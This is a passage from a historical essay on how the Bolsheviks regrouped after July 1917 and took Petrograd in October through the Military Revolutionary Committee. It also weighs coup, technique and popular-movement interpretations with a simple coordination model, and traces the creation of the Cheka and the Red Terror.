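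The methods that had won the party its support also helped cause the defeat. Local Bolsheviks knew the mood of their own regiments well, but the party was strongest in the angriest units, whose mood was a poor guide to the rest of the garrison or to the provinces. Agitators also found it hard to tell soldiers to wait after months of telling them the government had to go.

### Arrests and recovery

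Government troops ransacked the party's offices and printing shop. Lenin went into hiding, and the authorities banned *Soldatskaia Pravda* and arrested much of the Military Organization's junior leadership. On 11 July Kerensky approved a plan by General G. D. Romanovskii to remove the garrison's 100,000 least reliable men. The army would disband six regiments that had joined the rising at or near full strength and send their men to the front, except those already in jail.

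Alexander Shlyapnikov, who had led the Bolsheviks in Petrograd in February, wrote that the party became "semi-illegal" and had to rely mainly on trade unions and factory committees. Brewminate's *The Cossacks and the Counter-Revolution in Russia in 1918*, which quotes him, adds that audiences shouted down Bolshevik speakers and recruitment dried up.

The party recovered within two months, partly because the government did not finish suppressing it. The government removed only some of the unreliable troops, because most commanders at the front did not want them. A special commission gathered persuasive evidence of the Bolsheviks' part in the rising, but the government did not publish it or try any of the arrested Bolsheviks. The top leaders of the Military Organization escaped arrest and rebuilt its cells, and the soldiers' newspaper soon reappeared under another title.

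The continuing war helped the Bolsheviks even more. The offensive collapsed, the Germans broke through, and the Soviet's leaders shared the government's disgrace because they had backed the war effort. The Bolsheviks were the only major party that had not backed it. In his history of the revolution, Trotsky records several Bolshevik victories before General Kornilov's attempt to impose military rule. In one, on 20 August, a conference of factory committees in Kiev passed a Bolshevik resolution by 161 votes to 35. Trotsky, as a party leader, had an interest in showing that the party's rise owed little to luck, but the votes suggest that workers, at least, were already returning to it.

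### The Kornilov affair

Lavr Kornilov became supreme commander of the army on 18 July. Some conservative politicians, officers and industrialists hoped he would become a military dictator. On 27 August, after ambiguous exchanges with Kerensky, he ordered troops to advance on Petrograd. Siegelbaum's *Kornilov Affair* attributes their failure mainly to the Soviet, which mobilised workers and soldiers against them. Railway workers halted the trains carrying Kornilov's men, while Red Guards (units of armed workers) and parts of the garrison defended the capital. Kornilov was under arrest by 31 August.

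Others joined the Bolsheviks in this defence, but Rabinowitch, in a 2010 lecture in Berlin, credited the Bolsheviks in the city and national soviet leadership with a central part in organising it. Their party gained more from it than any other. The government had to free imprisoned Bolsheviks and allow their supporters to be armed. Officers lost what remained of their moral authority, and Bolshevik warnings about a counter-revolution now looked correct. Soldiers also knew that Kerensky had negotiated with Kornilov about restoring the death penalty and curbing their committees, so they saw both men as conspirators against them.

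In the following weeks the Military Organization started or expanded cells in regiments where it had been weak, including the four guards regiments that had refused to march in July. Bolsheviks took control of several regimental committees. Even the units that had done most to put down the July rising now passed Bolshevik resolutions for soviet power.

### The majority in the Petrograd Soviet

On 31 August the Petrograd Soviet passed a Bolshevik resolution on state power for the first time. Socialism Today, a socialist magazine, dates the vote to 1 September and gives the result as 279 to 115, when the Mensheviks and Socialist Revolutionaries still had a majority of the deputies. The Soviet's presidium resigned, and the contest went to a fuller session on 9 September. The Bolsheviks won by 519 votes to 412, with 67 abstentions, according to encspb.ru. *Rise and Fall of Democracy in Russia*,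 by W. S. Woytinsky, the commissar of the Northern Front at the time of the Kornilov affair, gives the result as 513 to 474, also with 67 abstentions.

Woytinsky also credits the victory to a "left bloc", not to the Bolsheviks alone. By his figures, the bloc won slightly less than half of all votes, counting abstentions. *Bolsheviks Seize Power*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, points out that the swing to the left after the Kornilov affair also strengthened radical Socialist Revolutionaries and Mensheviks. So the victory was narrow, and some of the people behind it wanted a coalition of all socialist parties. On 25 September the Soviet elected Trotsky as its chairman, three weeks after he left prison.

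Control of the Soviet gave the Bolsheviks an authority they did not have as a party. Rabinowitch concludes that most soldiers with any political loyalty were loyal to the Soviet rather than the Bolsheviks. In mid-October one district organiser told a party meeting that people in his area would come out against the government if the Soviet asked them to, but few would do so for the party.

### Why a loose party did well

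Rabinowitch found that after the July defeat the party stayed as open to argument as before, and its leaders kept responding to rapid changes in the popular mood. In the preface to his latest book (University of Pittsburgh Press, 2026), he recalls that this surprised him, because he had begun his research on October thinking the party must have tightened its discipline. He credits its success to this openness and responsiveness, and to a popular programme of peace, land, bread and power for soviets that included all the socialist parties.

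Lenin's reversals provide some of the best evidence for this view. After July he gave up on the soviets because his opponents controlled them. He wanted to drop the slogan "All Power to the Soviets", concentrate on the factory committees and prepare an independent rising. Rabinowitch recounts that moderates on the Central Committee resisted, as did Petrograd organisers at every level, who knew how attached workers and soldiers were to their soviets. The Sixth Party Congress withdrew the slogan but kept the party at work in the soviets. After the Kornilov affair the party quietly brought the slogan back. The philosopher Peter Hallward says that activists in closer touch with local members persuaded Lenin to return to it. If the party had left the soviets in July, it could hardly have won the Petrograd Soviet in September.

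In mid-September Lenin wrote from Finland demanding that the party overthrow the government at once. The Central Committee members in Petrograd set his letters aside and even considered burning them. Rabinowitch believes that an attempt then would have ended in a worse defeat than the one in July. Nobody can test that, but according to Stalin, Lenin later admitted that his plan might have been disastrous.

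Outside the capital the leadership had even less control. Blanc cites the historian Hugh Phillips, who found no sign in the archives of Tver, a provincial city, of a national network that took orders from Petrograd. He also quotes the historian Robert Service, who wrote that "insubordination was the rule of the day" whenever lower bodies thought an important question was at stake. Local leaders could lose control too. In April a regional party meeting overruled the Kiev committee, which had opposed the demand for soviet power. Blanc argues that the Bolsheviks avoided a major split because they agreed on the war, land and soviet power, and that their organisation had little to do with it. *Lenin and the Bolshevik Party* (Le Blanc, 2018) gives more weight to central leadership and describes how it interacted with local autonomy.

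Openness also did harm, since it had let the Military Organization drift into the July rising. The dissenters were better informed in September than in July. Activists had pushed the party forward in July because of the mood in a few regiments. The people who held it back in September were working in Petrograd and knew the city's mood better than Lenin, who was hiding in Finland.

### What agitators supplied besides words

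Much of the agitators' language was repetitive, and AI systems could take over writing it more easily than the rest of their work. But members of a Bolshevik cell in an army company were also in the barracks when an order arrived, and could argue about it with men who knew them. Yevgenia Bosh, a Bolshevik, toured the front lines in Ukraine to address mass meetings of soldiers, according to Socialism Today.

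Agitators in the regiments also shared their listeners' risks. They could receive the same transfer orders, and after July many of them, including young officers, went to prison. In October the Soviet's Military Revolutionary Committee sent some of these officers to the regiments as commissars, and Rabinowitch writes that almost all the troops welcomed them enthusiastically. Their time in prison may have helped, but the soldiers also had good reason to welcome the commissars' mission.

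The agitators reported to the leadership on what people would do. On 15 October the Petersburg Committee heard from 19 district representatives. Eight thought the people in their districts were ready to fight, about six found the mood unclear, and five said people had no wish to come out. The next day Volodarskii, the committee's best agitator, told the Central Committee that he made public appeals daily and that the masses had responded "with bewilderment".

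Such reports were useful only if the people making them were willing to give their leaders bad news. Some speakers on 16 October were more hopeful than they had been the day before, and A. V. Shotman, who opposed immediate action, objected that the mood at earlier meetings had been much bleaker. N. V. Krylenko of the Military Organization reported that revolutionary feeling among the troops was falling. He said the soldiers needed an immediate reason to act, and that the government's latest attempt to move them out of Petrograd could provide one.

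## How power was taken in Petrograd in October 1917

The Bolsheviks took Petrograd in two stages. Over about two weeks they got the garrison to take its orders from the Petrograd Soviet instead of the government. Then, in about a day, a much smaller force occupied the main buildings and arrested the ministers. Lenin had asked for a quite different method in September. His colleagues chose this one largely because they doubted they could carry out his.

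### Lenin's September letters

Lenin made his case in two letters to the party's leaders between 12 and 14 September. In the first, *The Bolsheviks Must Assume Power* (published in 1921), he argued that the party could take power because it now had majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets. He thought Kerensky was about to surrender Petrograd to the Germans, so the party had to act quickly. He also expected Britain and Germany to make a separate peace at Russia's expense, which they never did. He called it naive to wait for a "formal" majority, but left the choice of day to those in touch with the workers and soldiers.

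The second letter, *Marxism and Insurrection* (published in 1921), was a reply to the charge of "Blanquism", the belief that a small conspiracy can seize power alone. Lenin answered that an insurrection had to rely on a class rather than a party, draw on a popular upsurge, and come when the movement was most active and its enemies most hesitant. He thought these conditions had been missing in July but now existed. He proposed setting up a headquarters, moving reliable regiments to the key points, occupying the telegraph and telephone exchange, and arresting the government and the General Staff. Troops were also to surround the theatre where the Democratic Conference, a large meeting of socialist parties and public bodies, was discussing the next government.

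Some of this list resembles what happened in October. But as Trotsky points out in *The History of the Russian Revolution*, Lenin's plan required the party to appeal directly to the factories and barracks, because the Soviet would never have agreed to arrest the conference. The plan would also have begun before anyone knew whom the garrison would obey.

The Central Committee discussed the letters on 15 September. It voted on whether to keep only one copy of them, with six in favour, four against and six abstaining, according to an editors' note to Lenin's first letter. It also defeated a motion against Lenin's proposals by Lev Kamenev, the leading opponent of an insurrection. The committee had neither accepted nor rejected an insurrection, and took no action on one for several weeks.

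### The vote of 10 October

Lenin's offer to resign from the Central Committee won over some of its members, and he moved to a secret apartment on the edge of Petrograd. On 10 October he argued his case in person. After debating through the night, the committee adopted his resolution, reproduced in *Central Committee Decides on Armed Uprising* (1917), by ten votes to two. Kamenev and Grigory Zinoviev, another of Lenin's closest colleagues, voted against it.

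According to an editors' note to another edition of Lenin's resolution, Trotsky abstained. This conflicts with Rabinowitch's count, in which twelve members attended and all but Kamenev and Zinoviev voted in favour. The full committee had 21 members, so fewer than half voted for an armed uprising. Their decision also pre-empted an emergency party congress planned for 17 October, which never met. Historians have searched the archives but have not found out how the party came to cancel it.

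The resolution declared that an uprising was inevitable and that the time was ripe, but it did not include a date or a plan. Lenin wanted to start the uprising from the Northern Congress of Soviets, a Bolshevik-controlled regional meeting that opened in Petrograd the next day. The delegates met for three days and passed militant resolutions, but they did not start an uprising.

The party then asked its local organisers what was possible. On 15 October they gave discouraging reports about the mood in the districts, and *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power* describes equally poor news about practical preparations. Almost every speaker that day and the next mentioned disorganised Red Guards or a shortage of weapons. V. I. Nevskii, a leader of the Military Organization, called the resolution premature. He said that nobody had secured the railway workers or the Fifth Army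 on the nearby Northern Front, and that peasants in several provinces had threatened to withhold bread if there was a rising. Some speakers were keener. Latsis reported that the workers of the Vyborg district, a centre of heavy industry, were preparing well and could be relied on.

On 16 October Lenin put his case to an enlarged meeting of the Central Committee. According to minutes reproduced by Wikirouge, he argued that the party did not have to fight the army, because one part of the army would fight another. His resolution passed by 19 votes to two, with four abstentions, by Project1917's count. This time the resolution left the timing and method of the uprising to the Central Committee and the Soviet together. Trotsky reads that wording as a concession to what Lenin had heard about the mood in the districts.

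Kamenev complained at the meeting that the party had done nothing in the week since the first vote. The official *History of the Civil War in the U.S.S.R.* says Lenin, Stalin and Sverdlov had kept their preparations secret, and describes staffs in every district, a code for announcing the date and a complete plan of operations. The reports of 15 and 16 October make this hard to believe. Nevskii would have had to help carry out such a plan, but he said technical preparations had not begun.

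Two days later Kamenev came close to revealing the party's intentions in *Novaia zhizn'*, a newspaper run by the writer Maxim Gorky. On the same day the national soviet leadership postponed the Second Congress of Soviets from 20 to 25 October. Lenin wanted to take power before the congress opened, so the delay gave his party five more days.

### The transfer order

The government gave the party the cause it lacked. On 5 October Kerensky told General Polkovnikov, who commanded the Petrograd Military District, to prepare his troops for the front. On 9 October General Cheremisov of the Northern Front confirmed the order and called it vital to the defence of the capital. Rabinowitch thinks the German threat was an excuse to get rid of the most unruly regiments. Russian commanders did not expect the Germans to attack the city soon, and Cheremisov doubted that such troops would help him.

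The soldiers concluded that Kerensky was trying to stifle the revolution, as they believed he had tried to do with Kornilov. The Bolsheviks encouraged this belief, and on 11 October their newspaper reminded readers that commanders had also demanded the removal of regiments from Petrograd shortly before Kornilov's revolt. Rumours that the government planned to move to Moscow, which later proved true, made the warning more plausible.

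Nearly all the large regiments that had refused to follow the Bolsheviks in July now rejected the government and promised to support the Petrograd Soviet. Cossack units and the regiments that had come from the front after July either declared neutrality or sided with the Soviet. The government tried to exploit the resentment of front-line soldiers, who wanted to be relieved, but the garrison's delegates avoided making a commitment when the two sides met at Pskov on 17 October.

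### The Military Revolutionary Committee

Even the Mensheviks accepted that the garrison would ignore an order unless the Soviet had some control over it. One of them, Mark Broido, urged the soldiers to prepare for transfer and proposed a Soviet committee to examine the city's defences. The Bolsheviks adopted the committee idea but used it to oppose the transfer.

Sources date the founding of the Military Revolutionary Committee (MRC) differently because the Soviet set it up in steps and writers choose different ones.

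| Date (Old Style) | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 October | The full Soviet votes for a committee on a Bolshevik motion |
| 12 October | The Soviet's Executive Committee adopts rules for it |
| 16 October | The committee comes into being officially |
| 20 October | It begins operations |

Rabinowitch dates the founding of the MRC to 9 October in his Berlin lecture and to 16 October in his study of the garrison. The later date makes the MRC look more like the party's instrument from the start, because the Bolshevik Central Committee had by then voted twice for an uprising. On 9 October it had not yet voted for one, and the Soviet was responding to the transfer order.

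The MRC had about 66 members, of whom 48 were Bolsheviks, 14 Left Socialist Revolutionaries and four anarchists by the usual count. The Bolsheviks chose P. E. Lazimir, a young Left Socialist Revolutionary, as its first chairman to make the committee seem non-party. Trotsky and the leaders of the Military Organization effectively controlled it once it began work. But Trotsky explains that they could not have asked the other members to set a date for an insurrection. They could only escalate the conflict day by day until nobody could back out.

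From 20 October the committee sent its own commissars, many of them members of the Military Organization, to regiments and arms depots, where they replaced the government's. On the evening of the 21st a delegation demanded that Polkovnikov submit his orders to the committee for approval. When he refused, the MRC got nearly the whole garrison to agree that orders without the committee's countersignature were invalid.

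The Soviet had held some authority over the garrison since the spring, but its Menshevik and Socialist Revolutionary leaders had rarely questioned the government's orders. Now people who openly wanted to remove the government could veto those orders.

The committee was also far better informed than its opponents. According to Trotsky, it received daily reports on every part of the garrison and could telephone a regiment's committee or send a cyclist with an order. Software could collect and sort such reports today, but the reports were useful mainly because the regiments had already agreed whose orders to follow.

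### The Soviet's name

Trotsky divides the people the party counted on into three groups. The first, mainly industrial workers, supported the Bolsheviks unconditionally. A larger group, including most of the soldiers, supported them as long as they acted through the soviets. The rest followed the soviets despite their Bolshevik majorities.

His examples show how literally people took the distinction. On 18 October delegates from the garrison reported that their regiments were waiting for the Soviet's call, and none of them mentioned the party, although Bolsheviks led many of the units. The Grenadier Regiment would come out only at the command of the Congress of Soviets. In one squad of army lorry drivers, the Bolsheviks failed to pass a motion for insurrection, but then passed one to come out for neither Bolsheviks nor Mensheviks and do whatever the congress demanded.

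Trotsky had a personal interest in this argument, because he had favoured acting through the Soviet and Stalin's supporters later attacked him for it. But the reports predate the rising, and party organisers gave them in private meetings, where they had no reason to understate the party's appeal. Rabinowitch finds that by mid-October the Petrograd leadership had also concluded that it should act through the Soviet, take only steps it could defend as protecting the Soviet, and leave the formal removal of the government to the congress. Moderates could accept this approach because they hoped for a coalition of socialist parties, and radicals because it was more likely to succeed.

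### 24 October

The government had been slow to see the danger. The foreign minister assured the British ambassador that an insurrection was impossible, and Trotsky writes that Polkovnikov sent Kerensky comforting reports because Kerensky needed them. On the night before the 24th the ministers finally decided to prosecute the MRC, close the Bolshevik newspapers and call in reliable troops.

At half past five in the morning, a government commissar arrived at the Bolshevik printing works with officer cadets, smashed the printing plates and sealed the building. Two workers ran to the MRC's headquarters at Smolny. The committee sent a company of the Litovsky Regiment and some sappers, who tore off the seals, and the newspaper came out a few hours late.

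The government also ordered the cruiser *Aurora*, whose crew favoured the Bolsheviks, to leave the city. The MRC told the crew to stay, and used the ship's radio to instruct garrisons on the approaches to Petrograd to stop any troops marching on the city. It told every regiment to prepare for battle because "the enemy of the people" had attacked during the night. The MRC could still claim that everything it did was defensive, and the government's raid had made that claim more believable.

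In the afternoon the MRC tried to win over a battalion of bicycle troops stationed in the Peter and Paul Fortress, which held the city's main arsenal. These men had helped to crush the July rising, and their officers still had some authority. The MRC invited them to a meeting where Trotsky and a general argued opposite sides, and all but thirty voted for Trotsky's resolution. Other men of the battalion had guarded the Winter Palace, the seat of government, since July. They now withdrew, and cadets had to replace them.

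### The occupations

The main operation began at about 2 a.m. on 25 October. Small parties, usually built around a few armed workers or sailors under a commissar, went to buildings that the MRC had assigned in advance. Trotsky's account gives these examples, including two from the evening before.

| Time | Target | Force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October, afternoon or evening | Telegraph station | One commissar and two soldiers of the regiment already guarding it | Staff gave way, though none was a Bolshevik |
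| 24 October, 9 p.m. | Government news agency | A small detachment of sailors | Sailors began censoring dispatches |
| 25 October, about 2 a.m. | Nikolaevsky railway station | A company of sappers | Government guard disappeared within a quarter of an hour |
| 25 October, about 7 a.m. | Telephone exchange | One company of soldiers | No fight; the palace lost its telephones |
| 25 October, about 7 a.m. | State Bank | About 40 sailors | Soldiers on guard did not resist |

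Trotsky admits that few people took notes and that later memories conflict, so the times are approximate. But officials on the government's side described the same thing. Polkovnikov reported that night that there were no street demonstrations or disorders, only "a regulated seizure of institutions". A general compared the government's position to being in the capital of a hostile state.

Trotsky estimated the overnight force at a few thousand Red Guards, two or three thousand sailors and about twenty companies of infantry. He thought that at most 25,000 to 30,000 people, roughly 1 percent of the city's population, had taken part by the end. The rest of the garrison stayed in barracks or kept to its usual patrols. A historian of the Red Guard insisted that armed workers had shown most of the initiative. Trotsky agreed, but added that the workers could simply walk into buildings because the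 soldiers supported them "or at least did not hinder them".

Lenin was still in hiding when the day's conflict began, and on the evening of the 24th he wrote to his colleagues to demand immediate action. He said that who should take power "is not important at present", since either the MRC or "some other institution" could do it. *Lenin Urges the Immediate Seizure of Power* (1917), an online edition of the letter, comments that people often cite it as proof that he directed the uprising, while others see it as an attempt to force decisions from outside. The second view fits the rest of the evidence better, since the MRC already commanded the garrison.

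Lenin made a difference once he reached Smolny. Rabinowitch concludes that the open effort to overthrow the government began only when Lenin intervened before dawn on the 25th. Trotsky maintains that the leaders had always meant to take power before the congress opened and talked of defence to hide this. Trotsky's own tactics on the 24th would look much the same under either account.

### The Winter Palace

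At 10 a.m. on the 25th, the MRC announced that it had deposed the Provisional Government. The ministers were still in the Winter Palace, except for Kerensky, who had driven out of the city unopposed that morning.

The attack on the Winter Palace was the worst-organised part of the rising. Its commanders planned a wide encirclement, although none of them had any real training for such an operation. While their detachments slowly formed a ring, cadets, Cossacks and a women's battalion entered the building to defend it. The commanders issued ultimatums and let the deadlines pass. Trotsky concedes that a sudden attack in the early morning would almost certainly have succeeded. The attackers took the palace and arrested the ministers at about two in the morning on 26 October.

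Because of the delay, the Congress of Soviets opened while the operation was still under way. Most delegates had arrived ready to vote for a government of socialist parties, and Rabinowitch thinks they would very probably have formed one. The attack ended that prospect. Even the Left Socialist Revolutionaries felt betrayed and at first refused to join a government, so Lenin formed one, Sovnarkom, from Bolsheviks alone.

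### Moscow

The struggle for Moscow lasted eight days, with pauses, although Lenin had thought it might be easier to take than Petrograd and had recommended starting there because there was "nobody to fight". The Bolsheviks had won 90 percent of the garrison's vote in September. N. I. Muralov, who helped lead the Bolshevik side, wrote that they outnumbered their opponents ten to one but did not know how to direct large numbers of people or fight in streets. Trotsky, who quotes him, puts more of the blame on political leaders who kept looking for a compromise. He adds that Moscow's workers and soldiers lacked fighting experience, since no insurrection had been needed there in February and the city had stayed calm in July.

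The two cities also differed in their preparation. Petrograd's soldiers spent two weeks arguing about the transfer order, and by the end each regiment had publicly declared whom it would obey. In Moscow, strikes dominated those weeks, and the soviet issued its first revolutionary decree only on 23 October. The decree required factory committees' consent to hiring and dismissals. Moscow's Bolsheviks had planned to build a confrontation around such decrees, but news from Petrograd forced them to act before they could. An officer reported from a Bolshevik military conference in Moscow that delegates could not tell whether the troops would come out for the party, though all of them might come out for the Soviet. Muralov's ten-to-one advantage was therefore mostly nominal until someone could bring the men into action.

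### Coups as a problem of coordination

Political scientists who study coups also have to explain why a few hundred soldiers sometimes defeat an army of many thousands. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argues that most coups are closer to a coordination game, in which each commander wants to end up on the same side as the others, than to a battle won by the stronger force or an election won by the side more officers prefer. Officers fear a civil war within the army more than they care who governs, so they try to work out who will win.

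Challengers therefore succeed when they convince the rest of the army that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", and it explains why plotters seize radio stations early. A broadcast reaches every unit at once, and each commander knows the others have heard it too.

A simple model, which is an illustration and not Singh's own, shows why most units might stay out. Suppose a unit gains *b* if it joins the winning side, loses *c* if it joins the losing side, and gets 0 if it remains neutral. Let *p* be the chance that the challenger wins. Joining the challenger is worth

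*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*,

which is greater than 0 only if *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*). By the same reasoning, a unit will fight for the government only if *p* < *b*/(*b* + *c*).

Defeat could mean prison or execution, while the reward for victory was modest, so it makes sense to set *c* higher than *b*. The values below use *b* = 1 and *c* = 3.

| Challenger's chance, *p* | Value of joining challenger | Value of joining government | Best choice |
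|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2.2 | 0.2 | Government |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | Neutral |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −2.2 | Challenger |

Units stay neutral whenever *p* is between 0.25 and 0.75, and the outcome then depends on the few who are willing to act anyway. The Provisional Government could rely on perhaps 10,000 people, so 25,000 to 30,000 active opponents were enough. If half the garrison had fought for the government, those opponents would have been outnumbered by about three to one. A visible success can also push *p* above 0.75, and neutral units then begin to join in.

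The transfer order would have changed this calculation. If a government victory meant that every garrison unit went to the front, staying neutral was no longer safe. Suppose each unit loses 2 whenever the government wins, even if it stayed neutral or helped the government, and that the loss of 3 for defeated rebels already includes this. Staying neutral is then worth −2(1 − *p*), and a unit will join the challenger once *p* passes 0.5 instead of 0.75. The threshold for fighting on the government's side stays at 0.25. Kerensky had therefore given his soldiers a reason to join a rising even if they thought it only slightly more likely than not to succeed.

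The numbers are invented, and real regiments differed in what they wanted and knew. The Petrograd soldiers also had strong preferences, so October looks partly like Singh's election. But as one regiment after another voted publicly to obey the Soviet, each also learned that it would not be acting alone and that few others would defend the government. The MRC's announcement on the morning of the 25th worked the same way, because it treated the government's fall as settled sixteen hours before the arrests.

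Under the model, the government might also have survived by persuading the waverers that the rising would fail. Nikolai Sukhanov, a socialist who kept a detailed record of 1917, thought that 500 good soldiers could have captured Smolny as late as the night before the 24th, which might have done this. Trotsky replied that the government did not have 500 such men, that the first shot would have brought thousands to Smolny's defence, and that other headquarters would have taken over. Rabinowitch is less certain of the outcome. He thinks a few disciplined, well-armed units might have stopped the Bolsheviks, but considers it more important that the government could find almost none.

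### Coup, technique or popular movement

The idea that October was a coup began with the Bolsheviks' opponents. Rabinowitch grew up among Russian émigrés who agreed that a small group of fanatics had seized power with German money. The émigré historian Sergei Melgunov stressed how little force the Bolsheviks used and how badly the government used its own. Richard Pipes, in *The Russian Revolution* (1990), calls October a classic coup d'état.

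There is good evidence for this view in the final stage. Ten people voted for the uprising in secret, about 1 percent of the city's people took part, and most of those who had promised to support the Soviet had not agreed to a date or a plan. The timing is even stronger evidence, because the congress was about to replace the Provisional Government anyway, so the attack was not needed to remove Kerensky. Rabinowitch, who rejects the word "coup" as a full description, thinks Lenin's main purpose was to prevent a coalition in which moderate socialists would have had real influence. The historian Robert Daniels likewise argues that the break with the moderates gave Lenin a freedom he could not otherwise have had.

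But the coup theory does not explain why the garrison deserted the government. The Bolsheviks had argued their case in newspapers and at open meetings for months, and the soldiers had voted on it. The small number of people who took part on the 25th shows little about support for the Bolsheviks, since by then almost nobody was still defending the government.

The Italian writer Curzio Malaparte offered a different explanation in *Coup d'État: The Technique of Revolution*. He thought Trotsky had found a method of seizing a modern state's vital points with small trained squads, and that it would work in any country, whatever its political condition. The occupation of the exchange, the stations and the bank does resemble such a method, but Trotsky himself ridiculed the book, and the events support him. Two soldiers could take the telegraph station because their regiment was already guarding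 it and had changed its allegiance. Where the attackers met organised resistance, at the Winter Palace and in Moscow, their technique was poor. Malaparte describes the last day fairly well, but the squads succeeded that day because troops had changed their allegiance in the previous weeks.

Rabinowitch sees October as a popular movement that ended in armed action. Workers and soldiers were disappointed with the results of February, and the MRC had disarmed the government politically before Lenin's assault began. Trotsky similarly says the Bolsheviks could finish with a "conspiracy" because the majority already supported them. The garrison's resolutions, the failure of the transfer order and the nearly bloodless occupations support this account. It is also the only one of the three that explains why the same party failed in July and succeeded in October.

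The weakness of this interpretation is the word "popular", which can suggest more enthusiasm than there was. The district organisers had found that many people would defend the Soviet but few wanted to attack. Rabinowitch himself describes the garrison as an unstable mob that mostly wanted to avoid the front, and notes that sailors and Red Guards proved more reliable once real fighting began. The movement decided that Kerensky would fall, but a much smaller group decided who would replace him. By Rabinowitch's account, the vast majority of Petrograd's soldiers did not support an exclusively Bolshevik government.

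## How the Cheka was built

The soldiers' promise to defend the Petrograd Soviet did not extend to a government of Bolsheviks alone, so Sovnarkom could not count on them against its opponents at home. On 7 December 1917 (20 December in the Western calendar), it created its own force, the All-Russian Extraordinary Commission for Combating Counter-Revolution and Sabotage. Russians called it the Cheka, after the initials of the words for "Extraordinary Commission". It began with about 40 officials. Four years later it had some 90,000 office staff and more than 120,000 troops.

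### From the MRC to the Cheka

For six weeks after the rising, the MRC did the new government's police work as well as jobs ranging from opening a cheap canteen to supplying artificial limbs to war veterans. According to a history chapter on the blog Exploring Real History (2017), MRC officials drew up more than 6,000 orders in 53 days, or over 110 a day, mostly on old bits of paper. About twenty people signed as chairman or secretary, so it must often have been hard to tell who had approved what.

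Felix Dzerzhinsky, the first head of the Cheka, was a Polish Bolshevik who belonged to the small group that ran the MRC. In November he had reorganised the Petrograd militia, the Provisional Government's police force. Its senior officials refused to work for the MRC, and he approved the arrest of their chief. But about 6,000 militiamen agreed to stay and 600 refused, according to a pro-Soviet account on the blog Neodemocracy (2019). Those figures may be unreliable, but they suggest that most ordinary policemen would work for whoever was in charge. The Cheka also took over methods, and some staff, from the Okhrana, the tsar's political police, according to *What's the context? 20 December 1917* (2017), a British government history blog.

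The MRC announced its dissolution on 5 December, when a strike by state officials was threatening to stop the new government from working. Martyn Latsis, who became one of the Cheka's leaders, lists this strike first among the reasons he gives in *Why the Cheka was Created* (1921). He adds risings by officer cadets and former officers, a planned railway strike, the hostility of the Mensheviks and right-wing Socialist Revolutionaries, profiteering, and the German advance. He also writes that the Cheka had to protect the rear of the Red Army, but this is hindsight, because Sovnarkom had not yet created that army.

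Literary Hub's *How the Red Army's Campaign of Terror Helped Cement Communist Control* rejects this defence. It argues that the Bolsheviks founded the Cheka well before the civil war began in earnest, and that rulers who know they are in a minority usually turn to terror first. The date shows that Lenin wanted a political police before he faced large armies, although he had publicly maintained that a workers' state would not need one. But the powers he first gave the Cheka suggest that he had not yet decided on mass executions.

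### Powers in law and in practice

At first the Cheka could investigate people but not try them. Boston University's *Terror and Policing in Revolutionary Russia* describes the Cheka's task as preliminary investigation, and Latsis confirms that it had to hand suspects over to a revolutionary court. It could impose only punishments such as confiscating people's property, withdrawing their ration cards or publishing their names as enemies of the people. At the end of January 1918 Sovnarkom narrowed the Cheka's role to detecting and suppressing crimes against the revolution, and gave the investigation of cases to a commission attached to the court.

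The Cheka soon exceeded these limits. The Encyclopedia of Modern Ukraine states that it began mass shootings within months of its foundation and concealed how many people it killed, while the Bolsheviks claimed that political executions had started only in July 1918. From that autumn, the Cheka also sent suspects to camps without a court sentence. The soviets' Central Executive Committee legalized this on 17 February 1919, several months after it had become routine.

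### The Red Terror

On 30 August 1918 an assassin killed Moisei Uritsky, the head of the Petrograd Cheka. The same day, in Moscow, Lenin was shot and badly wounded. Bolshevik newspapers called for mass revenge. According to Time, *Izvestia* reported on 3 September that the authorities had executed over 500 hostages in Petrograd alone in the four days since the attack on Lenin. These executions came before Sovnarkom's 5 September decree on "Red Terror", which ordered mass shootings "without hesitation" and is often taken as the start of the terror.

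In *State-Building*, Siegelbaum also puts the executions in Petrograd at over 500. He cites the official figure of 6,300 Cheka executions in twenty provinces in 1918, but considers it "probably an understatement". The figure left out the rest of the country and depended on what local officials chose to report.

Other evidence supports his doubts. Latsis's published statistics include only 22 executions for the first half of 1918, while the émigré historian Melgunov (1925) counted 884 in *The red terror in Russia*. Central records could also be far too low in later years. Werth (2001), in *L'OGPU en 1924*, an archival study of the Cheka's successor, cites police statistics that record 2,550 death sentences in the whole Soviet Union in 1924, but research on that year's uprising in Georgia has found more than 12,000 summary executions there.

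Estimates for the Cheka's whole existence differ much more. Latsis's figures add up to 12,733 executions between 1918 and 1920. The History Learning Site mentions a former Cheka member who, in 1929, put the total at 50,000. The standard study, Leggett's *The Cheka* (1981), gives a much higher figure. *Reign of terror*, Jolliffe's (1981) review of the book, reports about 280,000 deaths up to February 1922, about half from executions and half from the suppression of revolts. Some of the gap comes from what each writer counted, since a list of executions leaves out peasants who died when troops attacked their villages. The official numbers are best read as a minimum. According to National Geographic, the true total will probably never be known because of secrecy, censorship and the summary nature of many executions.

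### Local commissions and the 1918 statute

Through its first winter the Cheka worked mainly in Petrograd. In February 1918 it radioed all the soviets and asked them to form their own commissions. A conference in June drew up rules for these commissions. Leggett's bibliography lists the printed text, which its publishers marked "completely secret", so people under arrest could not find out what the rules were. By August there were 38 commissions in the provinces and about 75 in smaller districts, and by the end of the year the number in the districts had grown to 365.

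A statute of 2 November 1918 set out how the whole organisation fitted together. The text in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *All-Russian Cheka Created* (1918) includes these provisions:

- The central commission was an organ of Sovnarkom, which appointed its members and approved its budget.
- Its chairman sat on the board of the interior ministry, and the interior and justice ministries each had representatives in the commission.
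- The central commission coordinated the local ones, which had jurisdiction over all cases of counter-revolution, profiteering and crime.
- Central and local commissions could keep their own military units, under the control of the Revolutionary War Council, which ran the army.

Ministers had formal powers to choose the Cheka's leaders, limit its money and watch its meetings, but these did not protect people arrested in provincial cities such as Saratov. The local commissions' jurisdiction was so wide that they could pursue almost any offence. The government abolished the smallest of them, the district commissions, in January 1919.

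### Office staff and troops

Popular accounts of the Cheka's size disagree because they mix different kinds of personnel. Alpha History describes the Cheka growing from a couple of hundred agents to over 100,000 employees within two years, while the History Learning Site gives at least 200,000 "members" in 1921.

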